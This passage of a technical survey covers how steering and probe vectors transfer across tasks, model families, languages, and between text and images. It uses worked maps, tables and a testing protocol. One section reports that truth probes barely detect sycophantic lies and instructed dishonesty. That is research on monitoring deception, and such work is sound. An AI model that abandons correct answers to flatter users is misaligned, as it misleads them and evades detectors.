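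The logit difference has no upper limit, so it avoids this ceiling. But a vector can still overshoot, as Im and Li's may have.

### Whether truth has one direction

Transfer may also fail because the model represents the behaviour differently in different settings. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for truth, mainly with logistic regression probes instead of LAT.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task usually fail on others, and that most pairs of probes are nearly perpendicular. But it counts any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, which includes angles just over 60 degrees. The failures to transfer are therefore stronger evidence than the angles.

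Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested five kinds of truth: truth by definition, facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and ethical truth (descriptions of acceptable behaviour). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUROC of only 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it mostly ranked false statements above true ones.

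These results fit the earlier finding that LAT's honesty vector does not separate honesty from obedience. They also suggest that chat training contributes to the problem, because probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model but only 0.62 in the chat version.

A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and that training on one kind of truth may fail to find it. But a joint probe can succeed by adding separate directions together. If truth lies along (1, 0) for facts and (0, 1) for sycophantic answers, the direction (1, 1) detects both, even if the model computes them separately. The steering results give this explanation some support, since specific directions made the model favour correct answers more, while the general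 direction slightly reduced its performance. Because the joint probe was trained on every kind, its success also doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

Angles can exaggerate the disagreement between probes. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine similarity by the covariance Σ of the test data:

*cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))*

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. But if the hidden states vary only in their first number, both directions rank every input identically, and the weighted similarity is 1. Weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary similarity. Some improvement is expected, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, the other's accuracy must depend on how closely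 their scores agree. The measure also requires data from the new task, so it can't predict transfer before that data is collected.

Asking the model to judge truth may bring the directions closer together. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one set of arithmetic statements detected factual truth with an AUROC of 0.96 without instructions, but probes trained on a second set transferred weakly. With instructions to evaluate the statements, the scores rose to 1.00 and 0.96, respectively. This supports including the question in LAT's concept template. The benefit didn't extend to harder tasks, where the hidden states for true and false statements remained mixed.

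### Testing a vector for transfer

The following protocol separates these causes as far as possible.

1. Keep the vector, sign, layer and coefficient chosen on the original data.
2. Compute the directional agreement and d′ before steering. Low values suggest that the vector will be unreliable even on familiar inputs.
3. Change one thing at a time, starting with the wording, then the answer format, then the subject. Include a related task that uses the same answer labels and that the model already does well.
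4. On each test set, add one comparison to the controls listed earlier: a vector computed from separate examples of the new kind.
5. Record the effect on every input. Report the mean, the median and the share of anti-steerable inputs, and break the results down by answer label and by whether the unsteered model already showed the behaviour.
6. For reading, report the AUROC on each dataset without reversing the vector to suit it. A score of 0.28 is a failure, even though reversing the vector would make it 0.72.

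Suppose a researcher tests a vector for caution on 200 new questions and finds an average steerability of 0.9. The slopes have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error is 2/√200, or about 0.14, and the average is more than six standard errors above zero. A vector computed for the new questions has an average steerability of 1.1, so the relative steerability is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and the original vector transfers well by these measures.

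The results for individual inputs are much less reassuring.

| Cautious answer | Questions | Average steerability | Anti-steerable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −0.4 | 61 |
| B | 100 | 2.2 | 7 |
| All | 200 | 0.9 | 68 |

The vector moves 34% of the inputs the wrong way, and most of them are questions where "A" is the cautious answer. If caution and the letter have separate effects, c and b, then c + b = 2.2 when the cautious answer is "B" and c − b = −0.4 when it is "A". So c = 0.9 and b = 1.3, which means the vector pushes the model towards "B" more strongly than towards caution. If the cautious answer is "A" as often as "B", the letter effect cancels in the average, but both effects still apply to each individual question.

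## Transfer across languages, models and media

If a vector still works in another model, language or medium, researchers don't have to write new stimuli for that setting. Some of the evidence for transfer shows only that two directions are similar, as measured by angles, clusters or correlations. To show that one can replace the other, a researcher has to read or steer with it and compare the result with that of a vector computed in the new setting. Most of the vectors below are again mean differences, not LAT's principal components.

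### Why a vector can't simply be copied

A concept vector from GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers and a hidden state in LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096, so the two cannot be added. Models of equal width also use different axes, because training doesn't make the twelfth number of a hidden state mean the same thing in both. Murphy and Brostow (2026) give the general reason in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. Multiplying a layer's hidden states by an invertible matrix M and building M⁻¹ into the layers that follow changes the network's directions but not its output.

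A researcher therefore has to fit a map between the two models. This takes pairs of vectors, such as the hidden states aᵢ and bᵢ that models A and B produce for the same text. The least-squares map is the matrix W that minimises

*Σ ‖W aᵢ − bᵢ‖²*

after subtracting each model's average, and the transferred vector is Wv. W can rotate, stretch and shear. Between the two models above it would contain about 6.6 million numbers, so with few pairs it can fit accidents of the sample. Ridge regression reduces this risk by adding a penalty for large entries.

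The orthogonal Procrustes map, R, minimises the same error but can only rotate or reflect, which preserves lengths and angles. (If the widths differ, it does this within a subspace that the paired data match up.) To find R, one factorises the matrix Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, UDVᵀ, and leaves out the stretch:

*R = UVᵀ*

Suppose that four texts produce these hidden states:

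| Text | Model A | Model B | Model B, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

Model B's states are model A's states rotated by 90 degrees. Both maps send (x, y) to (−y, x), so v = (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Copying v unchanged into model B would have failed completely, because v is perpendicular to the correct vector.

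In the last column, model B also stretches its first axis threefold. The least-squares map now sends (x, y) to (−3y, x) and v to (−1.8, 0.8), which is exactly the shift in B that corresponds to adding v in A. The Procrustes map still sends v to (−0.6, 0.8), which is 29 degrees away from that shift.

Stretching also means that reading and steering need different vectors. Model A's score is 0.8x + 0.6y. A state (p, q) in the stretched model has x = q and y = −p/3, so the same score is −0.2p + 0.8q. The reading vector is therefore (−0.2, 0.8), while the steering vector is (−1.8, 0.8). In general, a steering vector v becomes Wv and a reading vector v becomes (W⁻¹)ᵀv. The two results agree for every v only if W is a rotation or reflection, so a map that transfers steering well may still produce a poor detector.

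### From one language model to another

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit the map between models without running any text through them. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so every token has an unembedding vector in each of them. A model compares this vector with its final hidden state to score that token as the next one. Their method, EMB2EMB, fits the map by least squares on the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens and applies it to steering vectors from the middle of the network.

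Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. They also transferred vectors for toxicity between four sizes of GPT-2. In most cases, the transferred vector had similar effects to the target model's own. They suggest that this works because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so a shift towards certain tokens in a middle layer can persist to the final layer. The tokens closest to a transferred vector for preferring immediate rewards included "simpler" and "immediate".

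The positions of tokens relative to one another were also similar across most of the GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, but less so across the Gemma 2 models. Lee and colleagues didn't try to transfer steering vectors between Gemma 2 models, so their results don't show whether transfer depends on this similarity. They also compared only models from the same family, whose training data probably overlap.

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transfer concepts between model families. They start from an "atlas", a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with labelled features. They run 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model, keep each activation's highest value in each text because the tokenizers differ, and fit a map between the two models' activations. In one test, they computed vectors for ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, both in the atlas and directly in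 Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much each vector, at its best strength, increased the number of texts expressing the concept, as a percentage of the possible increase.

| Layer of Llama | Llama's own vector | Transferred by Procrustes | Transferred by covariance | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
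| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Llama's own vectors do better at four of the five layers, and their average effect across all five is 5.6 points higher. The Procrustes vectors achieve 85% of that average effect and do far better than random vectors, so they work in the other model. But the measure is only whether the concept appears, so a vector could score well while making the text less coherent.

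The covariance map, which simply records which features of the two models rise and fall together, shows how misleading a similarity score can be. In a separate test on layer 19, Puri and colleagues measured whether a transferred concept picked out the same texts as the original. Covariance had an AUROC of 0.82, close to the 0.86 for Procrustes, yet its vectors had less than a quarter of the steering effect at that layer. (Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, separated the two better, at 0.23 and 0.49.)

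Fitting a good map also takes a lot of text. The Procrustes AUROC was only 0.71 with 1,000 texts and reached 0.84 with about 50,000. LAT needs far fewer stimuli, so for a single vector it is usually better to run LAT in the new model. Fitting a map makes more sense for transferring a large library of labelled features.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation is enough to transfer word vectors between models. At a given layer, they computed the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce each word, averaged over many contexts. They used 6,000 words to fit maps between 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, then transferred the vectors for 300 other words.

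They measured the pattern of side effects. For example, steering towards "dog" should make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". They used rank correlation to compare the changes in the likelihood of 2,499 other words with those caused by the receiving model's own vector.

| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map fitted on unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
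| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The shuffled control shows that an arbitrary rotation does not work. The fitted rotation achieves 92% of the correlation of ridge regression, so most of what a linear map can transfer doesn't require stretching. The third row suggests a weakness in EMB2EMB's approach. The gap was wider in earlier layers, where the map fitted on unembedding vectors reached only 0.44 to 0.48, so for steering early in the network it is better to fit the map at the layer being steered.

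Rotations may work well because these models rescale each hidden state before a layer uses it. Later layers can compensate for a rotation of the rescaled states but not for an uneven stretch, so the angles between a model's directions aren't arbitrary. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that they do because both learn the same relations from the same world.

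The two comparisons disagree about linear regression, which did much worse than Procrustes in Atlas-Alignment. Unstable weights may explain this, because Puri and colleagues used no penalty and had about 16,000 atlas features, many of which presumably overlap or seldom occur. Murphy and Brostow's measure leaves out the target word, so it shows that a transferred vector has similar side effects but not that it is equally strong. Their vectors represent single words, which may transfer more easily than concepts such as honesty or power-seeking.

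### Carrying reasoning into a vision-language model

*L2V-CoT* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses LAT to transfer step-by-step reasoning from a language model to vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

1. Take 400 problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a step-by-step answer and a direct one.
2. Run both answers through a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and record the last token's hidden state at a middle layer.
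3. Subtract direct from step-by-step in each pair and average the differences. (This replaces LAT's usual PCA.)
4. Treat the vector's numbers as successive samples of a sound wave. Keep the slow waves, discard the fast ones, and resample the result to the vision-language model's width.
5. Restore the vector's original length, multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the hidden states at one layer. Then rescale each hidden state to the length it had before.

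The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks, most of them about visual mathematics. "Own vector" refers to an earlier method that computes its vector from prompts in the vision-language model itself. Fine-tuning used the same data as the transferred vector.

| Model | No steering | Own vector | Fine-tuning | L2V-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next 8B | 27.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
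| InternVL2 8B | 39.8 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 40.7 | 42.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Idefics2 8B | 32.0 | 32.8 | 34.2 | 35.2 |

The average gain is 3.7 percentage points, and the largest on a single benchmark is 8.6. Steering also made the answers longer, as one would expect if the models were reasoning more. The unsteered models already had an instruction to answer step by step, so steering had an effect beyond that of the instruction.

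The fourth step has no obvious reason to work, because the numbers in a hidden state have no natural order. Reordering them consistently throughout a model would leave its output unchanged but change which part of the vector counts as a slow wave. The method also does not fit a map between the two models' axes, so the resampled vector could point in an almost arbitrary direction in the new model.

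Zhan and colleagues justify the step by showing that the two models' vectors look alike. Before filtering, the pairwise differences had a total variance of 1,117.8 in the vision-language model and 176.7 in the language model. Filtering reduced the first figure to 197.7, and the two sets then overlapped when projected onto one dimension. But two sets of vectors can be equally spread out and still point in different directions, as vectors scattered around (3, 0) and (0, 3) do.

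The steering results are better evidence. Larger source models produced larger gains, and replacing the resampling with simple interpolation lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered model, so not every disturbance helps. But Zhan and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of equal smoothness and length. They also chose the layer and steering strength separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the gains.

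A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning. In one example, the model has to find the distance from a circle's centre to a chord of length 8 when the radius is 5. The steered model treats the distance as the hypotenuse and calculates 9.43, but still picks the correct option, 3.

### From one language to another

Within one multilingual model, a vector found in one language can be used in another without a mapping, because the hidden states share the same axes. But the model may represent a concept differently in each language.

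In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that move hidden states for text in another language towards those for the same text in English. They then applied one language's vector to another language and found that transfer was weaker between languages whose representations were further apart. They tested only six pairs, such as Spanish to German and Japanese to Chinese, and chose all six for their similarity, so the range of distances was narrow.

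They also report that vectors from languages further from English do more harm to performance on English prompts. Their numbers for Llama 2 7B don't show this clearly. On English mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.4% with the French vector, but only to 30.8% with the Bengali one.

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of languages. They subtracted the average hidden state of negative words from that of positive words, using either an English word list or combined lists from 11 languages. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. The table gives success rates in per cent.

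| Model | Language | English vector | Multilingual vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | English | 95.0 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Japanese | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Basque | 54.7 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hausa | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Sundanese | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Chinese | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sundanese | 7.5 | 5.9 |

In Gemma, the English vector works in all these languages, though much less well in Sundanese than in English. The multilingual vector did better in 14 of the 21 pairings of a model with a medium- or low-resource language, so its advantage is inconsistent. It was also built using words from every test language, so these results don't show how well it would work in a new one.

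In Llama 3.2, sentiment vectors were closely aligned across languages, yet steering almost always failed in Javanese and Sundanese. Laurent and colleagues attribute this partly to how the model's hidden states are scaled. Another possible cause is that the model writes these languages too poorly to express a chosen sentiment in them.

Steering with a correct direction can still fail if the vector is too long relative to the language's hidden states. In Gemma, Javanese hidden states have a length of about 2,000, while the multilingual vector has a length of about 5,000. Adding the vector at full strength made the output incoherent. Setting the coefficient as a fraction of the typical hidden-state length in each language would address this.

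Steering vectors for figurative language can transfer across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm by subtracting the average for literal image captions from the average for figurative texts. They then had four models continue ordinary captions in six languages, using vectors from the other languages. Over 408 comparisons, the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. Of these comparisons, 233 showed significant gains, 6 showed significant losses and 169 showed no clear effect. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor but only 1.0 for sarcasm.

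Transfer depended on which language supplied the vector and which received it. In Qwen3 8B, vectors from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points, but vectors from other languages lowered it slightly in Bengali. German vectors raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while vectors from other languages raised it in German by 19.4. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry. A language's own vectors aren't always the best ones for steering it. In the same model, German text contained the intended figure 20.2% of the time with German vectors and 27.2% with vectors from other languages.

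To find out what the languages share, Liu and colleagues took each target language and averaged the vectors from all the others. This average steered as well as or better than the target language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. They also removed the component along the average from each language's own vector, and the remainder steered worse than the full vector in all 24. The shared component therefore accounts for much of the steering effect.

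The vectors may not represent metaphor or irony specifically. The figurative and literal texts came from different sources, so the vectors could also capture genre. Averages from other figures of speech also increased the intended one. When the researchers replaced the literal captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets, the gains remained positive on average, so genre can't fully explain them.

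### Between text and images

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate text and images one token at a time with the same weights. As with languages, sharing weights makes a map between the two media unnecessary. For each of eight concepts, they computed one mean-difference vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of images edited in opposite directions. They then added each vector to both text and image tokens during generation.

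An AI judge compared each steered output with an unsteered one and said which showed more of the concept. Zeng and colleagues averaged its success over a range of strengths and divided the result for the transferred vector by the result for the medium's own vector:

*recovery = score of the transferred vector / score of the medium's own vector*

In UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model, recovery at the middle layers averaged 84% for images and 74% for text. Emotion transferred well both ways. Size transferred from text to images but poorly from images to text, and left versus right mostly failed. Some vectors for concepts specific to one medium had recognisable effects in the other. A vector for formal language produced pictures with more formal clothing, and one for low image resolution made the text shorter and less certain.

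In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 110% and 120%, mostly because the image vectors steered poorly. They scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A judge who guessed every time and never called a tie would produce a score of 0.5.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the directions of each concept's text and image vectors. The models' hidden states for text and images were clearly separated, but for many concepts the two vectors pointed in similar directions. Vectors closer in direction tended to transfer better, but a small angle can't replace a steering test for any particular concept.

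Murphy and Brostow used rotations to transfer word vectors between separate models for text and images. They rotated the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model into Qwen3-VL 2B, a vision-language model, and added it to the hidden states for a photograph of a dog. The model then identified an elephant. Such swaps succeeded 87% of the time across their test pairs, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. When they applied the swap to the hidden states for only half of an image containing two dogs, the model identified the new object in that half in 92% of tests, and never did so with a shuffled rotation.

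Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match. The researchers therefore also used image classifiers trained without text. Language-model vectors raised the classifiers' scores for the intended class, and classifier vectors raised the probability of the intended word in language models. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of models.

The rotations achieved 84 to 85% of the effect of the best linear map, but only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers went to related classes, so much of what transferred was a general category rather than the particular object.
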